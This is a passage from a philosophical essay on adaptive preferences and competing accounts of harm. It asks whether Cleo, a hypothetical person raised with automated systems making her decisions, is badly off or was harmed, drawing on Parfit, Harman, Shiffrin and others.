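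Nussbaum hopes to justify the list by finding agreement among people from many cultures who have reflected carefully on what a good life needs. Begon notes that this could be circular, because people with unreliable preferences are excluded, and only those who value the items on the list count as having reliable ones. If most of the world's people had grown up like Cleo, a consensus that planning one's life is essential would have to exclude most of them.

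Leaving people out in this way can also be insulting. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum's approach would dismiss disabled people who say they are flourishing as having merely adapted to a worse life. Terlazzo distinguishes two ways a state could disrespect people whose preferences conflict with the list. It could force them to live by the list, which Nussbaum rules out, or it could leave them alone but officially treat their preferences as worthless, which Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's view still does. Forcing Cleo to make her own decisions would be disrespectful in the first way, and a government leaflet calling her life stunted would be disrespectful in the second.

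This is a good reason to be careful about what anyone does to Cleo, but it doesn't show that she is well off, since an insulting claim can be true. Barnes's example also differs from Cleo's case in the evidence available. Many disabled people became disabled as adults and can compare both lives from experience, so they know more than the outsiders who overrule them. Cleo and Ann have no such experience.

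### Taking Cleo at her word

H. E. Baber, in *Adaptive Preference* (2007), argues that the familiar examples of adaptive preference give no reason to abandon desire theories. Most of the people in them prefer deprivation only to the even worse alternatives on offer. A labourer who accepts half a man's wage because she would otherwise earn nothing still wants the full wage, and would take it if offered. A desire theorist can therefore say that she is badly off because she isn't getting what she wants. If someone does prefer the life she has, and would keep it even if she had better options, Baber sees no reason to deny that she benefits from getting it.

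By this reasoning Cleo is doing well, though her refusal of the month isn't the best evidence of it. Nobody can offer her Ann's life, because it includes abilities that took Ann twenty years to develop. Cleo turned down a month of making decisions without knowing how, and a person who can't swim may refuse an hour in the deep end without having any view about swimming. So her refusal, like the labourer's choice, partly reflects how poor her options were. Still, the example stipulates that she doesn't want agency at all, and Baber would accept that even if the refusal didn't prove it.

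Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. Dorsey accepts that the examples are troubling but denies that this is because the preferences in them are adaptive. We can test this by varying one feature at a time. Suppose a woman grew up with good doctors and little else and came to value her health above everything. Her preference is a response to limited options but seems fine. Now suppose a man with every option open to him comes to prefer a life of being beaten. His preference isn't adaptive, but it is at least as worrying as that of someone who adapted to beatings, so the worry depends on what people prefer rather than how they came to prefer it.

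If Dorsey is right, calling Cleo's preference adaptive doesn't show that anything is wrong with her life. Someone who thinks her life goes badly has to explain what is bad about lacking agency, and that explanation would also have to apply to a person who had many options and drifted into delegating everything. The origin of Cleo's preference still affects how much evidence her contentment provides. If the systems would have made her content with whatever life they gave her, her contentment is very weak evidence about which life is good for her.

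Begon distinguishes between a preference being a bad guide to what is good for a person and its being a bad guide to what she is entitled to. Either can be true without the other. A widow in the Bengal famine may have sensibly preferred that her children eat first, because she cared more about them than about herself or expected them to support her later. Her preference may then have been a good guide to her own interests, but no official could justly have cited it as a reason to send her less food. Similarly, Cleo might be right that agency would do nothing for her, even though her society still owed her the chance to acquire it. She would then have a complaint about justice, but that wouldn't show that her life goes badly.

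### The horizon problem

Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, argues that people have limited horizons, meaning that they can't appreciate some facts about their own lives. These limits come from their values and their sense of their own worth as well as from what they know. On this view, a library wouldn't be enough to fix Cleo's problem, even if it told her about things she can't now conceive of and so can't want.

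Hawkins gives the example of Celie, the heroine of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, who stays for years with a husband who beats her. Celie surely knows that some women leave such husbands. She may not know how well she would manage alone, and better information could correct that. But after years of hearing that she is stupid and ugly, she feels worthless. Someone who feels worthless can see that another life is happier without thinking it is meant for her. Similarly, talented people with low self-esteem can spend years in therapy even though they know how much they have achieved.

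In another of Hawkins's examples, a woman grows up believing that wives should serve their husbands. She eats too little so that the men can eat their fill, and she is often exhausted, lonely and sad. Even if she learned all about the healthier lives of women elsewhere, her values might still lead her to reject those lives as improper for a woman.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to deal with such cases by requiring that a person be informed and that her values be her own. He drew on a test by John Christman, under which a value is roughly her own if she would not have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how it was happening. Hawkins thinks the wife would pass. As a girl she trusted her parents and teachers, and she had no prior belief that one-sided teaching is something to resist. To resist it, she would already have needed some of the values her upbringing left out.

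Cleo would pass for the same reason. If she had watched the systems encourage her interest in gardening and let her interest in politics drop, she would have seen caretakers she trusted doing what they had always done. Full information might not change her mind either, because a self-directed life might sound tiring to her.

Hawkins thinks that a good life must be one the person could appreciate *while living it*, but that people needn't be able to recognise a bad life as bad from their current perspective. The wife's healthier life would be better for her because she would appreciate it if she were living it and had the values that go with it, even though nobody can convince her of this today.

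This only partly helps with Cleo's case. If she had grown up like Ann, she would presumably have valued directing her own life, so that life passes Hawkins's test. But she also values the life she has, so it passes too. The wife's hunger, loneliness and sadness break the tie in her case, and her values stop her from seeing how bad they are. Cleo isn't suffering, so nothing comparable breaks the tie for her.

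### Asking someone who has tried both

Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking only people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, it is the better pleasure, and if they disagree, the majority decides. Mill was confident that they would choose the pleasures that use the higher faculties. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and said that fools who disagree do so because they "only know their own side of the question".

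Ann and Cleo also each know only their own side. Ben is the obvious judge, since he has tried both, and he prefers delegation. Mill's reply to cases like Ben's was that the capacity for nobler feelings is like a tender plant that dies without nourishment, and that people who settle for lower pleasures have usually lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones. That may well be true of Ben at seventy. But if we treat choosing delegation as proof that someone has lost the capacity to judge, the remaining judges will all agree only because we excluded everyone who disagreed.

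A fairer test would be to ask many people like Ben during their first year or two of delegation, while they could still easily run their own affairs, and see how many go back. The result would be evidence for Ann's side if nearly all went back, and for Cleo's if nearly all kept delegating. Researchers could do this only while there were still people like Ben to ask.

Even then, Ben could report only on what delegation is like for someone who spent forty years directing himself. He remembers making his own decisions, and perhaps has the satisfaction of feeling he has earned a rest. He doesn't know what it is like never to have decided anything important. Once his generation had died, nobody would have tried both lives, except anyone who grew up like Cleo and took over their own affairs as an adult.

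Such latecomers' testimony would be valuable but not ideal. They would come disproportionately from those who already found the idea attractive, and learning as adults what Ann learned as a child might be quite different. *Recovery from Early Blindness* (1963), by the psychologists Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace, describes a comparable case. Sidney Bradford lost his sight as a baby and regained it through surgery at 52. He was delighted at first, then became depressed, and he often sat in the dark in the evening without turning on the light. His reaction doesn't show that people who have always been able to see would be as well off blind. Similarly, if Cleo tried running her own life at thirty and hated it, we would learn only what it is like to start at that age.

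### Two points of view in one life

A latecomer who succeeded would pose a further problem, because what she wants would have changed. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences, such as becoming a parent, that a person can't fully imagine beforehand and that also change what she cares about. Afterwards she judges the experience by standards that it helped to create. If Cleo came to value her independence, her old self and her new self would each favour their own life, and her new self wouldn't be a neutral judge even though she had lived both.

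Terlazzo applies this idea to adaptive preferences in a later article, *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), where "prudentially bad" means bad for the person herself. Terlazzo argues that the same preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad for her from another. Once an experience has led someone to prefer a limited life, that life may be better for her than the alternatives. It may also be true that, from the standpoint of her earlier self, she would have been better off if another experience had changed her differently. Terlazzo thinks that both claims can be true under all the main theories of well-being.

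This makes sense of two judgements about Cleo that seem to conflict. It might be cruel to cut off her systems when she is thirty and make her manage without them, because delegation suits the person she has become. It might also have been bad for her as a newborn that her parents set her on that path when Ann's was available. If both are true, her adult contentment is evidence about how to treat her now, but very poor evidence about how anyone should have raised her.

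The judgement about the newborn needs more support, however. When an adult faces a transformative experience, we can ask which future would best serve the projects and values she already has. A newborn has hardly any, and she will come to value whichever life she gets, so her existing wants can't show that Ann's path is better for her. To say that it is, we need to know which life would contain more pleasure or more of the things on an objective list, or would make better use of her native potential.

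Suppose Cleo's parents instead go ahead simply because they are confident that she will grow up glad they raised her this way. Elizabeth Harman examines this kind of reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). One of her examples is a couple deciding whether to have doctors cure their baby's deafness. If they leave him deaf, they will come to love the person he becomes, with his friends, his language and his way of living. They will then be glad they didn't have him cured, since a cure would have produced someone very different. Many deaf people would dispute Harman's assumption that a hearing life would have been better for him. But if we accept it, the parents' later gladness is reasonable and still doesn't show that they chose well.

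Harman's explanation is that people reasonably become attached to the actual people and lives around them, even when something else would have been better. A woman who had a child at fourteen can be wholeheartedly glad that this child exists, even if she should have waited. Likewise, when Cleo says she is glad of her upbringing, she is expressing an attachment to her own friends, tastes and habits. That attachment isn't irrational, but it doesn't justify her parents' decision.

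Ann is glad that she grew up deciding things for herself, but her gladness doesn't justify her parents' decision either. A couple with a newborn can expect the child to end up glad whichever way they raise her, so they have to choose between the two upbringings on some other basis.

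## Harm measured against another life the person might have had

The obvious way to judge is to ask which upbringing would leave the child better off. Many philosophers define harm by this kind of comparison, but they disagree about what to compare a person's condition with. Some compare it with her earlier condition, and others with how she would have been if things had gone differently. This matters for Cleo, who was never better off in the past but could have had another life.

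### Worse off than before

On the *temporal comparative account*, an event harms a person if and only if it makes her worse off than she was before.

Suppose we could score how well a life is going, and that Ben scored 90 just before he handed over his affairs, with 65 points from comfort (which here covers every kind of enjoyment and security) and 25 from agency. Now he scores 80, all from comfort. He is 10 points worse off, so the handover harmed him. If his agency had been worth only 10 points, he would have gone from 75 to 80, and the handover would have benefited him.

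Cleo has always scored zero for agency, and her comfort has stayed high. If harming someone means making them worse off than they were before, nothing in her upbringing harmed her, however many points agency is worth.

But the temporal account goes wrong in simpler cases. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, imagines someone who stops a surgeon from curing your blindness. That person has harmed you, even though you are as blind as you were before. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother wants him to stay ill and gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. She has plainly harmed him, even though he ends up no worse than he was before the drug.

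The temporal account can also count an act as harmful when it isn't. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) discusses Alastair Norcross's example of a dying patient whose pain is getting worse. A doctor gives him the best available treatment, which leaves him in more pain than before but less than he would have felt without it. On the temporal account, the doctor harmed him.

The account fits children especially badly because they normally gain abilities as they grow. If parents never spoke to their daughter, she would have no less language at four than she had at birth, so on this account their silence would not harm her. Cleo's upbringing doesn't count as a harm either, but that is little reason to think it didn't harm her.

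### Worse off than otherwise

The *counterfactual comparative account* covers all of these cases. An event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. The size of the harm is the difference between how well off she is and how well off she would have been. Without the events in question, the blind patient would have been able to see, the boy would have recovered, and the silent parents' daughter would have learned to talk.

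Cleo's life is worth 80, all from comfort. If her parents had raised her as Ann's parents raised Ann, she would have had 65 from comfort, because people who run their own lives have more worries and failures. She would also have had 25 from agency, for a total of 90, so growing up under full delegation harmed her by 10. But if agency is worth only 10, the other life would have been worth 75, and delegation benefited her by 5.

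Delegation gives Cleo 15 more points of comfort but takes away her agency, so it harms her only if agency is worth more than 15 points. A hedonist puts the value of agency at zero, since any pleasure Ann takes in deciding things is already part of her comfort score. An objective-list theorist who thinks agency is good for people still has to show that it is worth more than those 15 points before concluding that delegation harmed Cleo.

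Still, on this account, missing out on a better life is a loss, which is a reason to reject the claim that Cleo lost nothing.

But someone who has been harmed needn't be badly off. At 80, Cleo might be doing better than nearly everyone who has ever lived. Northcott considers an objection by the philosopher Matthew Hanser that comparative accounts consider only the gap between two levels of well-being, not how high or low they are. Northcott replies that, on a good measure of well-being, losing a hundred pounds would already be a larger loss for a poor man than for a rich one. That seems right about the size of a harm, but how much something harmed Cleo is still a different question from how well she is doing, and she could have a grievance about the harm while doing very well.

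The comparison also depends on the period measured. Learning to make decisions involves a lot of frustration, so Cleo may be better off than Ann at ten, and Ann may overtake her only in adulthood. The scores here cover whole lives.

### Harm in one respect, and harm on balance

Eggleston gives the example of a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination. The parent harms the child in one respect, but probably not overall.

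If agency is worth 10, delegation likewise harmed Cleo by 10 in agency and benefited her by 15 in comfort. Some disagreements about her may come from this ambiguity. One person says that the upbringing harmed her, meaning that it deprived her of something valuable, and another denies it, meaning that she was better off overall.

A harm in one respect is still worth avoiding if a better arrangement can avoid it. Suppose Cleo's parents had let the systems manage her money and health but left her to choose her own friends, studies and work. She might have had 75 from comfort and 8 of the possible 10 from agency, for a total of 83. Full delegation would then have been better for her than Ann's upbringing, which totals 75, but worse than this mixed one.

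Whether delegation harmed Cleo depends on which other life we compare hers with. Northcott thinks that every claim about harm contains a "rather than", even if the speaker leaves it out. On this view, delegation harmed Cleo compared with the mixed upbringing but benefited her compared with Ann's. Norcross holds a similar view, on which the conversation determines the relevant alternative. One of his examples is a father who leaves an undeserving son half of his estate. The will harms the son if people are discussing what he would have inherited without it, which is the whole estate, but benefits him if they are discussing what he deserves, which is nothing.

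Eggleston objects that people don't use the word "harm" this way. Everyone understands that "here" refers to different places when different people say it, but nobody would say, "Yesterday I truthfully called that act a harm, but it wasn't one." Eggleston defends comparing an act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing or hadn't been there.

This proposal works badly for parents. A baby whose parents do nothing will die, so almost any upbringing would count as a great benefit. If Cleo's parents hadn't been there, someone else would have raised her, and in her society that person would probably have used the same systems. It seems better to name the alternative, following Northcott. Below, the alternative is Ann's upbringing, and agency is worth 25 unless stated otherwise.

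### If others would have delegated anyway

Suppose that if Cleo's parents had refused to delegate her choices, her school would have handed them over to its own systems, and her employers would later have done the same. Suppose too that if her parents alone had delegated, her school and employers could not have undone the effects. Her scores would then be as follows.

| Who delegates Cleo's decisions | Cleo's score |
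|---|---|
| Parents, school and employers | 80 |
| School and employers only | 80 |
| Parents only | 80 |
| Nobody | 90 |

Her parents, the school and employers all did delegate. If only her parents had acted differently, she would still have scored 80, so their choice did not lower her score. The same is true of the school and employers, taken together. But the choices of all of them together lowered her score by 10 points.

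Philosophers call this kind of difficulty the *preemption problem*, because one cause acts before another that would have done as much damage or more. In an example from Johansson and Risberg, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would otherwise have been, so the counterfactual account implies that the Joker didn't harm him, which is absurd.

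Parfit answers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people can harm someone together even if none of them harms him individually. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference alone. Parfit says that they still harm him together, and that each acts wrongly as a member of the group that harms him. To exclude bystanders, he defines that group as the smallest one for which the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently.

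In Cleo's case the group consists of her parents, her school and her employers, but not her neighbours. Her parents would not be in it, however, if the school and employers could have brought her up to 90 whatever happened at home. Whether "everyone else would have done it" excuses the parents therefore depends on how much a school could do for a child whose family had never let her decide anything.

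Parfit also has an example that resembles the gradual spread of delegation. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but together they leave the victims in agony. Similarly, one app picks Cleo's books, another plans her weekends and a third suggests whom to sit with at lunch. None of them noticeably changes how much of her life she directs. Parfit would say that the people who deploy these apps could still be acting wrongly if they know that enough others are doing the same and that the combined effect is bad.

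Johansson and Risberg would rather give up the counterfactual account. They say that an event harms someone if it adversely affects her well-being. In their view, comparing outcomes can't fully capture what "adversely affects" means. A stock market crash can damage an economy even if some other disaster would have damaged it as much. Their account fits the Joker case, since everyone knows that tear gas is bad for eyes. It helps less with Cleo, because people disagree about whether delegation adversely affected her well-being.

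Northcott doubts that such cases refute the counterfactual account, because people's judgements about them are unstable. Suppose a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before some hired thugs arrive to do it. Most people say that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper. Suppose instead that a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, whom the drink makes ill. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons and would otherwise have given the new guest one of those. Most people say that the first guest harmed nobody. The two cases have the same structure, since the victim would have suffered anyway. Whether people compare Cleo's parents to the loan shark or to the first guest will probably depend on whether they already find delegation sinister or normal.

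### Withholding a benefit or inflicting a harm

The counterfactual account also has trouble with mere failures to help. If Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, who would have been better off with them, the account implies that Batman harmed Robin, which hardly anyone believes. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) counts the objection that the account blurs harming with merely failing to benefit among five serious ones, and argues that the account can answer them all if its comparisons are sensitive to context.

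Johansson and Risberg give a version closer to Cleo's case. Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs, which makes Robin much better off, but he would otherwise have given him an even better set. Compared with that, the gift counts as a harm, although it looks like a benefit. Someone who thinks Cleo is fine could compare her parents to Batman, because they gave her an excellent life, worth 80, when they might have given her a slightly better one.

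One can resist the comparison by separating whether someone is worse off from who is responsible for it. Northcott asks a friend to water his plants while he is away, but the friend forgets and the plants die. The Queen of England didn't water them either, but only the friend has harmed him. Northcott argues that we compare what happened with what would have happened if the friend had watered the plants, because the friend ought to have done so and nobody expected it of the Queen.

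Cleo's parents resemble the friend, since they took on her care. Whether they harm her by not teaching her to run her own life depends on what that care includes. Everyone agrees that it includes food and language, and few people think it includes violin lessons. If it also includes learning to run one's own life, parents who leave that out harm their child. Otherwise, they only withhold an extra, like the violin. We can't decide this from the scores, because the violin might be worth 10 points too. Some philosophers hold that a child has a right to an open future, which would make agency something parents owe their children.

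De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, traces the problems of omission and preemption to the counterfactual account's apparent neutrality between theories of well-being. The account is popular partly because of this neutrality, but people draw on their ideas about well-being whenever they judge whether something is a harm. If that is right, people excuse Batman at least partly because they think Robin can live perfectly well without golf clubs, and their verdict on Cleo's parents will depend on whether they think the same about agency.

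Cleo's parents may also have stopped her agency from developing, rather than merely failing to give her something. Toddlers try to decide things unprompted, and the systems presumably distracted Cleo whenever she did. That is more like giving a recovering boy a drug that stops his recovery than like keeping golf clubs from Robin. But Ann didn't become self-directed just because adults left her alone. Her parents let her waste her pocket money and then talked it over with her, and Cleo's parents never did anything like that.

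Cleo's upbringing therefore involved both interfering and withholding. The more agency a person would develop if adults stood back, the stronger the case that her parents inflicted a harm.

### When the arrangement settles who is born

All of these comparisons assume that Cleo would have existed in the other life. That is a safe assumption if her parents were choosing how to raise a baby they already had, but not if we imagine that her society had never adopted delegation.

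Who a person is depends on which egg and sperm she came from. Parfit says that a person would never have existed if she hadn't been conceived within a month of when she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* adds that even a split-second delay would very probably have let a different sperm cell fertilize the egg. Any large social change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so it soon affects who is born. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

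Delegation would probably change who is born faster than railways did, because the systems choose whom people see. Perhaps Cleo's parents met only because a system introduced them. If so, she would never have existed in a society without delegation, and the people scoring 90 there would have been other people. Since her life is well worth living, her society's adoption of delegation was not worse for her. This is the *non-identity problem*, and phrases like "the next generation" make it easy to overlook. Parfit gives the analogy of a general who always makes his side the winning side, which he might do by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Likewise, a government could make the next generation better off by improving particular people's lives or by causing different, luckier people to be born.

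Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) distinguishes the two kinds of choice with a pair of cases. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty. Refusing the treatment would be much worse for her child. Clare isn't pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Conceiving now wouldn't be worse for the child she has, who would otherwise never have lived.

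Cleo's parents, who already have a newborn, are in Ruth's position, while people deciding decades earlier whether their society should adopt delegation are in Clare's.

The adults around Cleo together harmed her by 10 by continuing the arrangement after she was born. If her parents, school and employers had all changed course when she was a baby, as they still could have, she would have scored 90. Her parents can appeal to preemption and say that their choice made no difference, because everyone else was already delegating. The people who set up the arrangement can say that she owes her life to it. Together these excuses can make it look as though nobody harmed her, but neither covers what the adults jointly did once she existed.

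### Wronging someone without making her worse off

The people who set up the arrangement may have wronged Cleo even if they didn't make her worse off. The philosopher James Woodward defended this kind of reply in a 1986 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In one example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on board, so the refusal saves Smith's life. The agent still wrongs him, because racial discrimination is unfair and stigmatising however it affects his other interests.

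Gregory Kavka's example of a slave child is closer to Cleo's situation. A couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave, for $50,000. Without the contract they would have had a different child or none, and this child's life is still worth living. So the couple hasn't made the child worse off, but on Woodward's approach they have violated the child's right not to be a slave. If people have a comparable right to direct their own lives, a society that creates people in order to raise them under full delegation could wrong them in the same way.

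Parfit thinks that people can waive such rights. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born wrote an angry letter to *The Times*, saying that his early years had been hard but he was glad to be alive. If someone told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could reply, Parfit says, that he waives this right, and Cleo would surely say the same.

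The philosopher David Velleman denies that people waive any claim by being glad to exist. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015) gives a reason to agree, which is that people's claims on one another may not depend only on how well off they end up. Cleo's waiver is also less convincing than the one from the man who wrote to *The Times*. He had learned to make up his own mind, while her complaint, if she has one, is that nobody let her learn to. We don't usually let people sign away a right when their ability to decide is in question. But someone who thinks Cleo is fine will say that she understands her life well enough to know she likes it.

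Parfit's later paper has a better argument. It adds a third woman, Sarah, who could only have children who would die at forty. Most people think it wouldn't be wrong for her to have a child, since the child's life would be well worth living. If Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if Clare acts wrongly and Sarah doesn't, the wrong must have to do with the other child Clare could have had, not with how she treats the child she has.

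This argument is persuasive about an incurable disease. Delegation is different because the adults could have stopped it at any time during Cleo's childhood. Even if creating her didn't wrong her, they may have wronged her afterwards by refusing to let her learn to decide.

### Worse, though worse for nobody

Parfit's own solution in 1984 was that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. He argued that when the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. A million people like Cleo, at 80 each, would be a worse outcome than a million different people like Ann, at 90 each, even though nobody in the first group could complain that she might have been someone in the second.

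Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether bad effects fall on people who would have existed anyway. He imagines two medical programmes, only one of which can go ahead. One would test pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise leave their children with a disability. The other would test women before they conceive and advise those with a different, temporary condition, which would cause the same disability, to wait two months. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the disability instead of 1,000 with it. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for particular children, whom treatment would have cured, while cancelling the other tests would be worse for nobody, since the children born with the disability would never have existed if their mothers had waited. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile.

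Michael Otsuka disagrees, arguing that it matters morally whether someone is worse off than she herself could have been. If he is right, Cleo's parents face an extra objection because they could have given this very child a better life. That objection doesn't apply to the people who adopted delegation before she was conceived. Fiona Woollard's *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* (2012) accepts that Parfit's principle may have a role, but argues that it can't by itself explain what is going on when people pollute future generations' environment.

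David Boonin grants that such choices can make things go worse but denies that they are wrong if they are worse for nobody. He compares them with failing to give money to an aid agency that would save a distant child. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse when the alternative would be worse for no one and has no other moral flaw. This principle applies clearly to someone who conceives a disabled child merely to avoid the inconvenience of taking pills, but less clearly to a society that adopts delegation, because refusing to delegate could deprive people already alive of a good deal of comfort and perhaps put them at a disadvantage against rival states.

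The principle also doesn't cover cases where the number of people differs. Suppose delegation makes raising children so easy that ten million people are born instead of eight million. At 80 points each, the ten million have a total of 800 million, while the eight million, at 90 each, have 720 million. The delegated society is better if we add up everyone's well-being and worse if we take the average. Adding up leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of people whose lives are excellent.

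By 2017, Parfit thought he had made a bad mistake by relying on a principle that leaves out what is good or bad for particular people. He proposed instead that an outcome can be better in one way because it benefits people more in total, and in another way because it benefits each person more. Coming into existence with a good life can count as a benefit. On this view, Cleo's existence benefits her, but a different person with Ann's upbringing would have received a larger benefit.

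Neither version implies that adopting delegation harmed Cleo, and neither determines how much agency is worth. If agency is worth 10 rather than 25, a million people like Ann would score 75 each, and the million Cleos would be the better outcome by Parfit's 1984 principle.

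## Harm as a bad condition, whatever the alternative

If we judge whether Cleo is harmed by comparing her life with another, the answer depends on which other life we pick, and it is unclear if she could never have had another. Some philosophers therefore drop the comparison. On the *non-comparative account*, to harm a person is to cause them to be in a condition that is bad in itself, whatever the alternative would have been. For example, a doctor can tell that a broken leg is bad for a patient without knowing how the leg was last week or how it would be if the accident hadn't happened.

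Dropping the comparison avoids the preemption and non-identity problems. If lacking agency is a bad condition, Cleo's parents harmed her by causing it, even if her school would otherwise have caused it a few years later. The condition can also be bad for her even if she would never have existed without the arrangement that produced it. We don't have to show that she lost anything or minds her condition, but we do have to decide what makes a condition bad and whether hers is.

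### Harman's list of bad states

Starting from clear cases, Elizabeth Harman (2004) claims in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* that an act harms a person if it causes that person pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity. *Harming as Causing Harm* (Harman 2009) has a longer list: pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. On her view, causing any of these is enough to harm someone, though there may be other ways to harm people.

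By this standard, a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient, who is in pain afterwards. Harman accepts this, but holds that the operation is permissible because it prevents a worse harm. The harm it does explains why surgery is a last resort. Providing benefits counts for less than preventing harm, so an act that harms someone isn't justified merely because it also gives her a larger amount of something good, such as pleasant experiences.

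On the counterfactual account, Cleo's 15 extra points of comfort can make up for her missing agency. But if lacking agency is a bad state, her parents can't justify causing it by extra pleasure alone. They could reply that much of her comfort consists of being spared worry and failure, and that Harman's list also includes mental discomfort.

The people who adopted delegation before Cleo was conceived would also lose their best excuse, which is that she owes her good life to them. Harman discusses a woman in a position like Clare's, who will have a blind child if she conceives now and a sighted one if she waits three months. If she goes ahead, she harms the child and also gives him a life worth living. But waiting would have given some other child a life worth living, so this benefit is no reason to go ahead rather than wait. Likewise, without delegation other people would have had good lives,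 so the adopters can't justify Cleo's condition by pointing to her good life.

All of this assumes that Cleo's condition belongs on the list. The only entry that might cover it is disability. If a stroke left a thirty-year-old woman unable to choose between two jobs or plan a month's spending, her doctors would call that a disability, and Cleo may manage little better. But Cleo has a healthy brain and only lacks practice, and nobody calls a person disabled because she never learned to swim. Harman does count some conditions that come purely from upbringing. In one example, a fourteen-year-old is too immature to look after her child properly, and the child's resulting trauma and emotional problems are a harm. Cleo has no trauma, so the list would need a separate entry for her condition.

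Such an entry could more easily cover the *ability* to direct one's life than the use of that ability. In his first year of delegation, Ben could still run his own affairs, and his health had not changed. If using the ability matters in its own right, an account of harm based on ailments will not count the failure to use it as a harm.

Harman discusses an enslaved couple in the American South in 1800 who are deciding whether to have a child, and counts the hardships of slavery among the bad effects on the child. This may seem a closer precedent for Cleo's case, but those hardships include cruelty and forced labour as well as having someone else direct one's life. Cleo suffers neither cruelty nor forced labour, and it is much less obvious that having someone else direct her life is a hardship by itself.

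### Whether "healthy" brings the comparison back

Harman proposes that what the items on the list have in common is that each falls short, in some respect, of normal health for the species. This is a comparison, and Harman had already defended it as one, arguing that even if "bad for her" always means "worse for her than something", that something can be life with a healthy body and mind rather than what would have happened otherwise.

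So there is a baseline, a healthy human being, but it avoids the earlier difficulties because what counts as healthy doesn't depend on what Cleo's school would have done or on who would have been born. The question is whether a healthy adult mind includes the ability to run one's own life. Toddlers try to make choices without anyone teaching them to, which suggests that the ability is part of normal development. However, many adults in history had little say over their work or marriage, and it would be strange to call them all unhealthy. They were less like Cleo than they first appear, because they still made thousands of smaller decisions with real consequences, such as when to cut the hay.

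Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, doubts that health is the right standard. Many harms leave a person's health unchanged, and Shiffrin wants a theory that explains what they share with injuries and diseases. Gardner, in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, objects to the appeal to species. Suppose biologists create a row of embryos running from fully human to fully goat, with slightly more goat DNA at each step. If there is a sharp line between the species, the two embryos on either side of it would grow into almost identical creatures with almost identical lives. Yet the one on the human side would fall short of the human norm, and so be in a bad state, while the other would be doing well for a goat. The example doesn't affect Cleo directly, since she is clearly human, but it raises the question of why species membership should matter so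 much. Jeff McMahan has compared the species standard with other standards for being badly off.

A more flexible version would set a separate minimum for each part of well-being and say that a person is in a bad state if she falls below any of them. Michael Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, sketches this view before rejecting it, and suggests that the minimum for autonomy might vary with a person's stage of life and projects. Cleo, at thirty, is far below a minimum based on her stage of life, but she may be above one based on her projects, because none of them requires her to decide anything. Choosing between these minimums nearly amounts to deciding whether Cleo is badly off, so the thresholds can't settle that question by themselves.

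### A clash or a gulf between a life and a will

Shiffrin herself explains harm through the will. In a 1999 article, *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, she described harms as conditions that create a "significant chasm or conflict" between a person's will and her experience, her life or her circumstances. Someone in pain feels it even though she wants it to stop, and a broken leg keeps her from going where she wants. The 2012 version similarly defines a harm as a condition so foreign or opposed to a person that there is a substantial clash, or a severe gulf, between it and her will.

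Nothing in Cleo's life clashes with what she wants. Shiffrin also denies that every obstacle to shaping one's own life is a harm. Nobody chooses her native language or her parents, and most people are no worse off for that. A person who understands her circumstances and has made them her own may avoid harm even if she can't replace the parts she didn't choose. Cleo seems to fit this description, at least once someone has explained how the systems work.

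The opposing case relies on the word "gulf". A thermostat normally controls a room's temperature, so the room matches the dial. Suppose instead that the thermostat doesn't control the heating, and someone keeps turning the dial to match the room. The dial and the room still agree, although the dial does nothing. Cleo's life matches her will in much the same way, because the systems adjusted her will to the life they had planned. Harman reads Shiffrin as saying, roughly, that all harms interfere with a person's running her life by her own will, and Cleo has hardly any such control.

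Both readings have some support in what Shiffrin wrote, but the first fits it better. She is trying to explain why a condition can be alien to the person in it, and Cleo is entirely at home in hers. To count Cleo as harmed, one has to say that a life can be alien to someone who feels at home in it, merely because her will didn't help to produce it. It would then be hard to explain why a native language isn't alien too, since its speaker's will didn't help to produce it either. One possible answer is that people use their native language to carry out their own decisions, whereas Cleo's upbringing left her with very little to decide.

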